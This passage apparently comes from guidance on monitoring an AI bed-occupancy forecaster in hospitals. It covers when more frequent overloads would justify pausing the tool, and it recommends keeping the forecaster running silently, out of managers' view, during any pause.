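- Overloads become more common than at similar hospitals that don't use the system, and a worse outbreak or a shortage of staff doesn't explain the difference.

A run of quiet weeks with the beds open isn't a reason to stop using the AI forecaster. If the authority does pause, it can go back to its admissions model and the doctor's estimates while the forecaster keeps running without managers seeing its forecasts. *Before Sepsis Strikes* recommends doing this before a hospital first uses a model, and such a silent phase works equally well during a pause.
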